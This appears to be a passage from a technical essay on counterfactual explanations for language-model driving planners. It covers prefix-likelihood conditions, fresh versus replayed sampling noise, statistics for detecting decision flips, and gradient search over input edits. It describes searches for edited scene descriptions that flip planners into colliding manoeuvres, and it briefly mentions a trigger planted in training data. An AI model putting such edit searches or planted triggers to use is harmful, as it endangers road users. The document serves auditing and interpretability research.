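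The effect of adding a likelihood condition depends on whether the prefix is kept from the original output or generated anew, which the formula does not specify. Some of the notation suggests a new prefix, since Cardiel and colleagues mark the original output with a superscript but omit it from the text before the decision step. They also remark that the position of the decision token may depend on the generated prefix. In their appendix, they feed edited inputs to the planners, but they examine the outputs only to compare the digit with the path after it. A planner that returned to its original digit and planned a matching path would also have passed that check.

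The collision counts are more informative. For the planner based on Llama 3, the search found an edited input that met all of Cardiel and colleagues' conditions in 46 of 75 test scenes, and 42 of those led to a collision. A planner that kept to its original, safe manoeuvre would seldom have collided, so if the colliding paths come from complete runs on the edited inputs, most of the flips still occur with a new prefix. Anyone who relies on the success rates can check in the released code which prefix the final selection uses.

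### Three conditions the claim could mean

The "preceding generation" could be any of three texts, which leads to three different conditions:

- *Old-prefix condition:* the text that the model wrote for the original input must still be likely for the edited input.
- *Actual-prefix condition:* whatever text comes before the flipped decision, old or new, must be likely for the edited input.
- *Edited-input condition:* the edited input must itself be likely text.

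The word "preserve" suggests the old-prefix condition. The edited-input condition is a looser but possible reading, because DRIV-EX generates the edited input token by token with a language model.

The fictional planner from the previous section shows how much the conditions differ. It writes either "keep" (k) or "overtake" (o) before it decides, and on the original input it writes k with probability 0.90.

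| Edit | Probability of the old prefix, k | Prefix before the flip | Probability of that prefix | Old-prefix condition | Actual-prefix condition | Decision probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | k | 0.02 | fails | fails | 0.061 |
| B | 0.15 | o | 0.85 | fails | holds | 0.815 |
| C | 0.88 | k | 0.88 | holds | holds | 0.73 |

The old-prefix condition correctly rejects Edit A, but it also rejects Edit B, the most effective of the three. Edit B works by changing what the planner writes, so it cannot leave the old text likely. A threshold of 0.1 would accept B and reject A, but only because of the numbers in this example. If a stronger version of B made the planner write o in 99% of runs, the probability of a lane change would rise to 0.94, but the edit would fail the condition by a wider margin than A does.

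In the real planner, an edit of only 2 km/h can have this effect. If the edit raises the speed of the vehicle ahead from 1 km/h below the target vehicle's speed to 1 km/h above it, a planner that has learned the labelling rules of Peng and colleagues should write "free" instead of "blocked", so the old prefix is now wrong.

Sideways velocity is a second example. Cardiel and colleagues inspected 19 edits, the closest to their originals, that turned a decision to keep the lane into a right lane change that caused a collision. The search had moved the sideways velocities from between −0.43 and 0 km/h to between −4.0 and −0.47 km/h. Only the larger changes cross the 1.5 km/h threshold in the labelling rules, so an edit to −4.0 should add a line to the "Thought" text and an edit to −0.47 should not. Both edits show the same dependence on sideways velocity, but under the old-prefix condition, the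 added line would count against the larger one.

The old-prefix condition has another problem, because the prefix names the manoeuvre before the planner outputs the digit that selects it. If the old prefix, which ends in "Following and keep lane", remained the planner's likely text for the edited scene, the digit could flip only by contradicting that line. For this planner, the condition would therefore mostly accept edits after which the text names one manoeuvre and the digit selects another.

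The actual-prefix condition gives the right verdict on all three edits. There is a mathematical reason for this, since the decision probability is a sum over prefixes and can't be smaller than any one of its terms:

P(d | x′) ≥ P(p | x′) · P(d | p, x′)

For Edit B, the term for o is 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81, and for Edit C the term for k is 0.88 × 0.70 = 0.62. A single term above one half guarantees that the planner changes lanes in most runs. For Edit A, the term for k is 0.012. A small term doesn't prove that lane changes are rare, because other prefixes might also lead to them, but here the only other prefix is o, which adds 0.049 for a total of 0.061. Real prefixes are dozens to thousands of tokens long. When their wording can vary, no single prefix is likely to have a probability near one half, so one term is unlikely to be enough to show that the planner changes lanes in most runs.

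The table describes the planner's responses and not the scenes, so it doesn't show whether A, B or C meets the edited-input condition. Edit A, for example, could be a natural change of speed. The edited-input condition is the plausibility condition already used for classifiers, and it is best kept separate from the likelihood of the output, since either can hold without the other. In one of the published driving examples, the new speed no longer fitted the truck's recorded positions, but the planner still produced a "Thought" text in the usual form.

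### When a likely prefix matters

If the auditor keeps the old prefix, the actual-prefix and old-prefix conditions are the same. This shared condition and the fixed-prefix test form a one-sided check. An edit that passes, like C, flips the decision after a text that the planner would still write, but only a new run can show whether an edit that fails is worthless, like A, or very good, like B.

The condition becomes indispensable when someone can choose the prefix. A search might adjust the prefix along with the input, or an auditor might sample many prefixes and keep one that leads to the target decision. In the fictional example, the auditor could then produce a "flip" without editing the scene, because the planner changes lanes on the *original* input with probability 0.95 once o is in place. Checking how likely the prefix is exposes this, because the planner writes o for that scene in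 only one run out of ten.

Searches that use gradients have a milder version of the problem. Cardiel and colleagues minimise the loss −log P(target digit | prefix, x), whose gradient is computed with the prefix held fixed because picking a token is not differentiable. When the prefix is k, an edit like A reduces this loss, but an edit like B doesn't, because it leaves the probability of a lane change after k at 0.05. The gradient therefore favours direct effects for whichever prefix is in use. A final check with a new prefix would remove edits like A from the results, but it would not recover edits like B that the search missed.

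A likelihood condition adds much less if the model writes a new prefix for the edited input. Under greedy decoding, the system can produce only one text for that input, so requiring a prefix that the system would write is the same as the regenerated-prefix test. If the system samples, the decision probability already weights each prefix by its likelihood, so a separate condition would count that likelihood twice.

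Requiring a likely generation could also reject good explanations. After some edit, the model might write any of a thousand thoughts, each with probability 0.001, and change lanes with probability 0.99 after every one. The decision is then almost certain, though each text that leads to it is unlikely. A model that reasons at length in free prose is closer to this case than to the planner with two thoughts.

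A greedy run can also mislead when the deployed system samples, because the likelihood of a text depends partly on how many other ways there are to say the same thing. Suppose that after an edit the model can express the thought "overtake" in only one way, with probability 0.28, and the thought "keep" in nine ways, with probability 0.08 each. If every version begins with a different token, greedy decoding writes "overtake", the most probable single text. With the same chances of a lane change as on the original input (0.95 after "overtake" and 0.05 after "keep"), the greedy run ends in a lane change. A sampling system would change lanes with probability 0.28 × 0.95 + 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.30. The edit therefore passes both the greedy test and any likelihood condition on its prefix, even though the sampling system would stay in its lane in 70% of runs.

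A single sampled run can also mislead when its prefix is likely. After Edit A, about one run in sixteen ends in a lane change, and four out of five of these runs go through o, the thought that the planner writes 98% of the time. The unlikely event is the decision after the prefix, so most of these runs would pass a likelihood check on the prefix alone. Requiring the target token to rank first works better here, because staying is still the most probable decision after o. Running the model again also works better.

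### Measuring the likelihood of a prefix

An auditor who has kept or chosen a prefix still has to decide what counts as likely. The starting point is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(p | x′) = Σₜ log P(pₜ | p₁, …, pₜ₋₁, x′)

Three invented texts show how the common measures behave:

| | 200 tokens, each at 0.9 | The same, but with one token at 0.000001 | 20 tokens, each at 0.4 |
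|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole text | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Geometric mean per token | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.4 |

An absolute threshold on the probability of the whole text fails because that probability depends strongly on length. The short text in the last column is about fifteen times as probable as the long one in the first, even though the model assigned a low probability to each of its tokens. A threshold low enough to admit ordinary long texts would admit almost any short one.

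Taking the geometric mean removes most of the dependence on length. (Perplexity, which researchers report more often, is its inverse.) But the mean can stay high even when one token is very unlikely. The second text contains a token that the model would write once in a million times, and its mean is still 0.84. Rigid templates make this worse, because most of their tokens are fixed wording that the planner predicts almost with certainty. If an edit lowers the sideways velocity from 3.49 to 0.40 km/h and the old "Thought" text still gives 3.49, only the few tokens in that number conflict directly with the new scene, and the rest of the template can keep the mean high.

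The lowest token probability shows such a step directly. It is the same kind of measure as the minimum fluency score, applied to the output instead of the input. But ordinary text also contains improbable tokens. Suppose that at each step there is a 0.5% chance of sampling a token whose probability is below 0.001. A sampled text of 200 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token, so a threshold of 0.001 would reject most texts of that length.

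The minimum also depends on the model's tokenization. If all values of a three-digit number are equally likely, the number has a probability of 0.001 as a single token, but each digit has a probability of 0.1 if the model splits the number into digits. For unedited scene descriptions, Cardiel and colleagues report a minimum fluency of 0.004 for Llama 3 and 0.03 for both Mistral and Qwen2.5. Tokenization may explain part of that gap, since a scene has on average 33 editable tokens for Llama 3 and 55 for the other two. Whatever the cause, a threshold chosen for one model would not suit another.

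One remedy is to divide each token's probability by that of the most probable token at the same step. One of ten equally likely digits then scores 1, while a token with probability 0.000001 scores close to 0 when another token was far more probable. Every token in greedily decoded text scores 1, as it should.

A further option is to compare the prefix with the original run. For the same text p under two inputs, the ratio is

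R = P(p | x′) / P(p | x)

Length is no longer a problem, because both probabilities cover the same tokens. For the old prefix k, the ratio is 0.02 for Edit A, 0.17 for Edit B and 0.98 for Edit C. It measures how much the edit changes the probability of the old text, and the contributions of individual tokens show where the change occurs. In the driving example, the probability would probably drop sharply at the old velocity and perhaps again at the name of the manoeuvre. This helps show how an edit works, but requiring a high ratio for validity would repeat the old-prefix condition and penalise Edit B.

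For a new prefix p′, length matters again if we compare P(p′ | x′) with P(p | x), the probability of the original prefix in the original run, because the two prefixes are different texts. If the planner lists one more notable feature, and the line takes 30 tokens at 0.9 each, the probability falls to about 4% of what it was, although nothing odd has happened. Comparing P(p′ | x′) with P(p′ | x) avoids this problem, but this measures only how much the edit changed the probability of p′. For Edit B and the thought o, the ratio is 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5, so the edit made the thought much more common. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand would give a higher ratio, and the thought would still be rare.

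The fairest comparison is with what the model normally writes for the edited input, x′. An auditor can sample, say, a hundred fresh prefixes for x′, find the lowest relative token probability in each, and see where the tested prefix's lowest value ranks among them. If it is below nearly all of them, the tested prefix contains a token that the model would hardly ever choose at that point. This method sets a separate threshold for each model and input. The fresh prefixes should be roughly as long as the tested one, because longer texts tend to have lower minima.

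Even so, a normal score shows only that the model *could* have written the text, not that it usually does. On the original input, the thought o would easily pass such a comparison because one run in ten produces it, but it leads to the less common decision. Finding out how often the model makes a given decision requires counting decisions across runs.

### A criterion, and the case for requiring only a flip

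A rule without a likelihood threshold is enough for someone who wants to know what the model would have decided. The rule applies the regenerated-prefix test with the deployed system's decoding method. If the system decodes greedily, the edited input is valid when the output contains the target decision. If the system samples, the edited input is valid when the target is the most common decision over repeated runs on it but was not the most common on the original input. In the fictional example, this rule rejects A and accepts B and C. The edited input must still meet the separate requirements of plausibility and proximity.

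The likelihood of the prefix is still needed for flips found with a kept or chosen prefix. If the prefix contains a step that the model would hardly ever take for the edited input, the flip shows how the model reacts to that text and should be reported that way. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, inserting the model's own sentences from other runs had little effect, which is a reason to be careful even with text that looks natural.

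Requiring only a flip has practical advantages too. It keeps the rule that Wachter and colleagues set for classifiers, but uses a complete run instead of a single evaluation. Researchers can therefore compare success rates across methods without first agreeing on a measure of likelihood, and they have no extra threshold to tune until the success rate looks good. Outsiders can also check for a flip when the provider hides the model's reasoning, but they could not check a likelihood condition in that case.

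The best argument for measuring likelihood anyway is that it saves compute. A search may try hundreds of candidate edits, and generating a long chain of reasoning for each one takes a lot of compute, while scoring the old prefix takes a single pass. An auditor could use the old prefix to find edits like C quickly and then confirm them with new runs. But this filter would discard edits like B, and in the study of job applications most of the effect of the candidate's name appeared to go through the reasoning.

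Neither rule protects against an edit that flips the decision by exploiting a quirk of the model. The published edit that turned a car into a very short truck relied on a link that the researchers had planted in the training data, yet the resulting "Thought" text would look ordinary among the planner's other outputs.

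## Sampled outputs: fresh runs or replayed randomness

A sampled decision can change between two runs on the same input, so a single run can't show that an edit caused a flip. Suppose a planner writes only the digit, with no prefix, and on some scene keeps its lane with probability 0.7, moves left with probability 0.2 and moves right with probability 0.1. An auditor sees it keep its lane, adds a comma to the scene description, runs it again and sees it move left. The comma may have had no effect, because a second run on the unedited scene would also have produced a different decision 30% of the time. If the auditor tries ten edits that have no effect, with one run each, there is a 97% chance of seeing at least one apparent flip.

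One remedy is to run the model many times on both the original and edited inputs and compare how often it makes each decision. The other is to hold the randomness fixed, so that any change in the output must come from the edit. A fresh-run counterfactual is an output generated with new randomness, and a replayed-noise counterfactual is one generated with random draws consistent with the original run. The two can give different probabilities that the same edit changes the decision, and researchers disagree about which one a counterfactual explanation needs.

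### Counting decisions over repeated runs

The share of n runs that end in a given decision estimates its decision probability p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p near 0.5 and 100 runs this is 0.05, so the 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points either side. With n runs on each input, the difference between the original probability p₁ and the edited probability p₂ has a standard error of

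√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Turning this around gives the number of runs to plan for:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. Telling 0.5 from 0.6 takes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs per input.

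| Original probability | Edited probability | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1,562 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 385 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 17 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, but the edits that make good explanations tend to have large effects. Edit B from the earlier example, which raised the probability of a lane change from 0.14 to 0.815, would be detectable after a handful of runs. Showing that Edit A lowered it to 0.061 would take about 224 runs per input.

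Establishing which decision is most common can take many more runs than detecting a change in the probabilities. Suppose an edit lowers the planner's probability of keeping the lane from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises its probability of moving left from 0.2 to 0.4, while moving right stays at 0.1. About 79 runs per input would usually detect the doubled probability of moving left. But keeping the lane is still the most common decision, so the edit fails a criterion that requires the most common decision to change. In 100 runs on the edited scene, moving left would outnumber keeping the lane by chance roughly one time in seven. Separating the two at the same error rates as the 79-run test takes about 700 runs.

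An auditor who can read this planner's token probabilities doesn't need repeated runs, because a single pass gives all three numbers exactly. If the planner writes a prefix before its decision, the decision probability is a sum over prefixes, so the auditor has to sample.

If an auditor searching for an edit tests 200 useless ones at the 5% level, about ten will appear to work. Even among edits that do work, the best score is probably inflated by chance. The auditor should therefore estimate the chosen edit's effect from new runs, excluding those used to select it.

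### Replaying the original randomness

Repeated runs show how often a decision would occur, but someone investigating an incident may want to know what would have happened in that particular run. Two groups independently proposed a way to answer this in 2024: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Both rely on Judea Pearl's distinction in causal inference between an intervention, which changes something and produces new outcomes, and a counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in one past case had something been different.

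To make the second idea precise, both groups describe text generation as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and some independent noise. For the token at position i, the equations are

Dᵢ = f(x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

yᵢ = g(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here the neural network f computes the distribution Dᵢ over the next token, and the sampler g picks the token from Dᵢ using the noise Uᵢ. All the randomness is in U, so once U is fixed, the input x determines the whole output. One can therefore edit x, keep U and compute the text that would have followed.

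This requires a specific sampler g, and both groups use the Gumbel-max trick. The sampler draws a separate noise value for every token v in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total score:

yᵢ = arg max over v of [ log Dᵢ(v) + Uᵢ(v) ]

Each noise value comes from the standard Gumbel distribution. One can generate it by drawing r uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log r). With this noise, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability that the network gave it. If each token v finishes a race at time exp(−U(v)) / D(v), the token with the highest score finishes first. These times follow exponential distributions with rates D(v), so each token's chance of finishing first is proportional to D(v).

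Two invented noise draws show what replay does to the planner's decision:

| | Keep | Left | Right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw: noise | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | |
| Score on the original scene | 0.54 | −0.81 | −2.20 | keep |
| Score on the edited scene | 0.21 | −0.12 | −2.20 | keep |
| Second draw: noise | 0.30 | 1.10 | −0.20 | |
| Score on the original scene | −0.06 | −0.51 | −2.50 | keep |
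| Score on the edited scene | −0.39 | 0.18 | −2.50 | left |

The planner keeps its lane on the original scene with either draw, but the edit changes the decision only with the second.

The two groups obtain the noise differently. Chatzi and colleagues record the state of the random number generator at each step so that they can regenerate the exact noise later. This takes far less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from a finished text. At each position, they draw a winning score for the token that appears in the text, then draw scores for all other tokens from Gumbel distributions cut off at the winning score. They subtract the network's contribution from each score to get the noise. Many noise draws would have produced the same text, and this procedure samples one of them, so repeating it gives a range of counterfactuals.

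We can calculate this range exactly for the planner that originally kept its lane. The edit makes "keep" less likely relative to both alternatives, so any noise that selects "keep" after the edit also selected it before. That noise has a total probability of 0.5, while all the noise that originally selected "keep" has a total probability of 0.7. The planner therefore keeps its lane in 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, of replays, compared with 50% of fresh runs. It moves left in 26.2% of replays and right in 2.4%.

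### Counterfactual stability

Chatzi and colleagues chose the Gumbel-max sampler because it has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the original run picked token t. On the edited input, replay can switch to another token v only if v's probability has grown by a larger factor than t's:

P(v | x′) / P(v | x) > P(t | x′) / P(t | x)

For instance, if an edit raises the original token's probability from 0.6 to 0.7 and the only alternative falls from 0.4 to 0.3, replay always returns the original token, while a fresh run would return the alternative 30% of the time. In the lane example, the probability of "right" stays at 0.1, but that of "keep" falls to 71% of its former value, so replay can still switch to "right".

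Systems that sample from a trimmed distribution, such as only the 30 most likely tokens, can lose this guarantee. Long outputs cause a different problem because each noise value is tied to a position in the output. If the edited scene leads a planner to list one more notable feature, the digit moves to a later position. The noise that favoured the original digit then applies to a word in the "Thought" text, and the digit gets noise that originally helped select a different token. From the extra feature onward, the replay is not much different from a fresh run, even though the auditor has reused every random number correctly.

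### What happens when researchers replay the noise

Chatzi and colleagues first tested a story that Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, had written about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island, loses everything and sails away in sorrow. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue from there. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. When they replayed the original noise, the model repeated the next sentence word for word, departed from the original partway through the one after, and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Changing a name that seems irrelevant to the plot had altered the token probabilities enough to change the ending.

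They then measured this on 2,000 questions people had asked chatbots, replacing one token in each answer and regenerating the rest. For both models they tested, the continuations were closer to the original with replayed noise than with fresh noise. This was also true with trimmed distributions, where stability is not guaranteed.

In their third experiment, Chatzi and colleagues tested for bias by having the models invent census records, changing the sex or race in each record, and replaying the later fields. In Llama's records, men and women had the same median income. In the replays, most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the original income distributions would not have revealed this. However, fresh runs on the edited records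 should show much the same average shift, since replay does not change how often each output occurs overall. Only replay can link a particular invented person to a particular alternative income.

Ravfogel and colleagues altered the model instead of the input and replayed the noise to test whether supposedly precise model edits have side effects. One technique rewrites a single fact in GPT2-XL, for example by moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They generated 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the Louvre and replayed the noise in the altered model. The replayed versions differed from the originals by about 10 to 15% in edit distance, and the other techniques changed the text more. On 75 sentences that did concern the Louvre, 54.6% of the replays placed it in Rome and 45.4% kept it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308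 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to control how similar a new text is to the original. The system rewrites a student's summary to earn a chosen score while staying close to the student's own text. It infers noise that would have made a language model write the original, multiplies it by a factor β and reuses it with an instruction to aim for the new score. A higher β gives a rewrite closer to the original. On one set of student summaries, agreement between the requested and the estimated score was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.33 for the best competing method. A method that replaced selected words stayed closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.50 compared with 0.39, but its agreement was only 0.10. The system also relies on a model trained to follow the scoring rubric, so the high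 agreement is not evidence for replay itself. The effect of β does show that replay pulls the new output towards the old one, which is helpful when rewriting a student's summary but may not be when explaining a model's decision.

### Beckers's case for fresh runs

This pull towards the original output is one of the main objections in Beckers (2026), *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, which first circulated as a 2025 preprint. To find out what a model might have written for a different prompt, Beckers argues, one should simply run it on that prompt. In symbols, for any edited input x′ that differs from x,

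P(output on x′ would have been y′ | output on x was y) = P(y′ | x′)

The right-hand side does not depend on the original output y. Beckers proves this for causal models in which sampling is itself random rather than determined by hidden noise. In such a model, the original run shows only that certain causes led to certain tokens. Because the prompt helps cause every token, editing it changes the causes of them all, so the original run gives no information about the new one.

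The proof assumes that sampling is truly random, but computers use deterministic number generators. Beckers replies that modelling the generator faithfully would make counterfactuals depend on irrelevant details. If the program takes its seed from the clock, for example, what the model would have said to a different prompt could depend on whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday. People who use a language model regard it as a set of probabilities, so the seed is not part of what they want explained.

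The choice of sampler also affects replays in the lane example. Many programs draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and assign each token a part of that range equal in length to its probability. If the tokens are ordered keep, left, right, the planner that originally kept its lane moves left in 28.6% of replays. If they are ordered left, right, keep, it does so in 14.3%. With Gumbel-max noise, the figure is 26.2%. All three samplers move left in 40% of fresh runs, so nobody could tell which one the planner uses by watching its choices. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that they have to assume a sampling mechanism, and defend theirs partly on the grounds that it has long been used to model human choice.

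Beckers also points out that replay requires access to the sampler, or at least to the token probabilities, which the providers of most commercial models do not give, whereas anyone who can send a prompt can do a fresh run. Beckers further argues that replay makes explanations unnecessarily hard to find, because it favours outputs close to the original and an explanation needs a substantially different one. In the lane example, replay lowers the chance of a flip to the left from 40% to 26%.

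Someone who wants stability can have it without replaying noise, according to Beckers. The method takes the probabilities for the edited input, removes the outputs that counterfactual stability excludes and rescales the rest. If the planner originally kept its lane, nothing is excluded, and the result is the same as for a fresh run. The other original decisions show a drawback:

| Original decision | Its probability | Replay: keep / left / right | Stability without replay: keep / left / right |
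|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.7 | 71.4% / 26.2% / 2.4% | 50% / 40% / 10% |
| Left | 0.2 | 0% / 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| Right | 0.1 | 0% / 16.7% / 83.3% | 0% / 80% / 20% |
| Weighted average | | 50% / 40% / 10% | 35% / 56% / 9% |

Replay reproduces the planner's true probabilities on the edited scene when averaged over what the planner might originally have done. Stability without replay puts "left" at 56%, although the planner would move left in only 40% of runs, so an auditor who used it to estimate decision probabilities would get them wrong. Plain fresh runs also give the right probabilities, and Beckers recommends them as the general method.

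Beckers also sketches a version for explanations. It would consider only outputs that differ greatly from the original output relative to the size of the edit, and that are at least as probable on the edited input as the original output was on the original input. The lane edit would fail the second condition, because "left" has a probability of only 0.4 after the edit, while "keep" had 0.7 before it. The paper is theoretical and does not test this version.

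### The case for replay

We can also answer part of Beckers's objection with the averages in the table. Replay makes flips rarer only given one particular original output. Averaged over all original outputs, "left" occurs in 40% of replays, which is the correct rate.

Sharing noise can also save a great deal of computation. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared language models by running them on the same questions with the same noise. The average difference between two models' scores is the same as with separate noise, but its variance is lower whenever the scores are positively correlated:

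variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 · covariance of the two scores

On several standard benchmarks, comparing two models using the same randomness required up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions as using fresh randomness for each. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already uses the Gumbel-max method, so running both models with the same random seed is enough to share the randomness.

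They compared models rather than edited inputs, but the formula applies to both. In the lane example, every run that chose "left" before the edit still chooses it when replayed, and the edit switches a further 20% of runs to "left". The variance of the difference falls from 0.40 to 0.16, so the auditor needs about 32 pairs of runs instead of 79. The reduction would be smaller for a planner that writes a long prefix, because the same noise stops producing matching tokens once the texts diverge.

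Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that when a judge compares responses in pairs, sharing noise can change the ranking of the models, even with unlimited samples. Any measure that depends on how outputs are paired has this problem, including the share of pairs in which an edit changes the decision. In the lane example, that share is 56% with separate noise and 22% with shared noise. Without an edit, it would be 46% with separate noise and zero with shared noise. Readers therefore can't interpret this "flip rate" unless the auditor says how the runs were paired, whereas a difference in decision probabilities means the same thing either way.

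The remaining argument for replay is that people ask about single events. If a car stayed in its lane and hit something, an investigator may want to know whether *that* run would have gone differently, and a stored generator state makes a definite answer possible. But the answer may reveal little about the planner. Suppose "keep" beat "left" by a score of only 0.05 in the original run. Any edit that raises the odds of "left" against "keep" by slightly more than 5% will then flip the decision. An auditor who searches for edits against one stored noise draw will tend to find edits like this, which flip the decision only because of a near tie and would change few of the next thousand runs.

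### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

Replay favours the original tokens, but a token can mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 now means facing the lion. Token-level replay makes option 2 more likely, so the agent's caution with the bear is treated as evidence that it would be reckless with the lion. If the new scene offers more options than the old one, there is no noise to replay for the extra ones.

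Their method adds a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious. It first infers noise from the meaning of the original action, ignoring the token. It then uses that noise to predict the meaning of the action in the new scene. Finally, it chooses among the actions with that meaning according to the model's own probabilities. In an invented example, the model would choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and only option 2 is reckless. If the method predicts a cautious action with probability 0.9, options 1 and 3 get 0.45 each and option 2 gets 0.10. An expert or another language model can supply the categories of meaning. The method needs only samples from the model under study.

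Pona and colleagues tested their method on short biographies, after altering GPT2-XL to write about women instead of men. The most likely profession in the counterfactual text differed from the original one in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with token-level replay. In a second test, they changed the last token of a Reddit comment's opening and tracked the emotion of the continuation. For GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with token-level replay. When another language model supplied the categories, the rates were 27% and 54%.

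These gaps result partly from the method's design, since it uses the original profession or emotion as evidence and the test then checks whether that profession or emotion has stayed the same. Pona and colleagues also treat a low rate of change as success, because they want to keep everything the edit should not affect. Someone looking for an explanation wants the decision to change, so Beckers's objection to closeness applies to meanings as well as tokens.

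The idea is still useful for deciding what counts as a flip. In the driving template, 0 always means keeping the lane, so comparing digits is safe. If an edit reorders or rewrites the options in a multiple-choice prompt, an auditor should compare the content of the chosen options. The same precaution applies to fresh runs.

### Replay when the environment is also random

The most direct test of replay on edited prompts comes from *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026). In the system it studies, an operator asks in plain language for a configuration of a 5G base station. A language model turns the request into settings, the network runs with them, and the model writes a report on the results. The operator may wonder what the report would have been if the request had specified, say, eight users instead of five.

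In the system Farzaneh and colleagues study, randomness comes from both the language model's sampler and the wireless network, since users are in random places and signals fade. They store the sampler's noise. The wireless network's noise is hidden, so they train a neural network to infer it from the settings and the measured results. They then replay both kinds of noise with the edited request, using a simplified simulator in place of the wireless network. They compare this method with a fresh run of the whole system on the edited request.

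Their replay came closer to the reference results in 100 test cases, with an average error of 0.15 for data throughput against 0.28 for the fresh run. GPT-4 judged the replayed report the better match to the reference in 92% of cases and the fresh one in 8%. However, the reference was a rerun on the edited request with the original random seed. The experiment therefore shows that replay can recover what would have happened under the same conditions, even with an imperfect simulator, but not that an operator should want this instead of the typical result.

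There is a good reason to replay the network's noise. Where the users stood that day is a fact about the situation, and an operator who asks about a different request means one made on that day, with those users. The seed that picked the model's words is not a fact about the situation in the same sense. In a driving incident, an investigator could similarly hold the other vehicles' behaviour fixed and run the planner many times with fresh noise.

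Farzaneh and colleagues also generate several candidate reports, using cases with known answers to calibrate when to stop. The operator can choose in advance how often the resulting set will contain at least one acceptable report. A set is less misleading than a single report because, when it is large and varied, the operator can see that the counterfactual is uncertain.

### Choosing a method for an explanation

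The choice depends on what the person receiving the explanation wants to know:

| Method | What one learns | What one needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs | How often the model would make each decision on the edited input | The ability to run the model repeatedly |
| Replay with stored noise | What this run would have produced on the edited input | A log of the generator's state and control of the sampler |
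| Replay with inferred noise | What runs that gave the original output would tend to produce on the edited input | Token probabilities and an assumed sampler |
| Abstract counterfactuals | What the model would tend to do if its original action reveals a lasting tendency, such as caution | Many samples and a set of categories |

For most explanations, fresh runs are the right choice. An applicant who reapplies with a higher salary, or a planner that encounters a similar scene next week, will get new random numbers, so it is of little practical use to know whether the old ones would have flipped the decision. Fresh runs also match the criterion that the target should become the most common decision.

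Replay can still help produce such an explanation. An auditor with access to the sampler can compare candidate edits efficiently by running them on many shared noise draws, as long as the final claim is about decision probabilities. For a single incident, the auditor can report the replayed result for that run alongside those probabilities. If the edit flips the logged run but raises the chance of the target decision only from 20% to 21%, the incident was a near tie, and the edit does not explain how the planner usually behaves.

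## Searching for the edit with access to the model's weights

Even on a rigid template, there are too many possible edits to try them all. Cardiel and colleagues allowed each editable token in a driving scene at most three values and still counted about 2.7 × 10¹¹ combinations for an average scene. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than eight years, even without writing a new prefix for any of them.

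Someone who has the model's weights can use gradients to narrow the search. A language model converts each input token to an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers, and the probabilities of the next token vary smoothly with those numbers. A single backward pass therefore shows, for every input token, which way to move its embedding to make the target decision more probable.

Tokens are discrete, which causes a problem at both ends of this computation. At the input, an embedding that has moved slightly almost never matches another token's embedding, so it no longer corresponds to any text. At the output, the model generates its prefix by choosing tokens, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves every choice the same. The gradient through these choices is therefore zero, even when a larger change to the input would produce a very different prefix. DRIV-EX addresses the first problem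 but only part of the second.

### From gradients to a candidate edit

DRIV-EX keeps a "soft" embedding eᵢ for each editable token, which can take any value and starts at the embedding of the original token. In each iteration, it first projects every soft embedding to the vocabulary token whose embedding v points in the most similar direction:

xᵢ = arg max over v of (eᵢ · v) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

The projected tokens form a discrete text x, which the planner can read. The loss is low when the target digit is probable after this text and the prefix:

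loss = −log P(target digit | prefix, x)

The projection has no useful gradient, because a small movement of eᵢ normally leaves the nearest token unchanged. DRIV-EX uses a common workaround, the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient of the loss at the projected embeddings and applies it unchanged to the soft ones. The Adam optimiser sets the step size.

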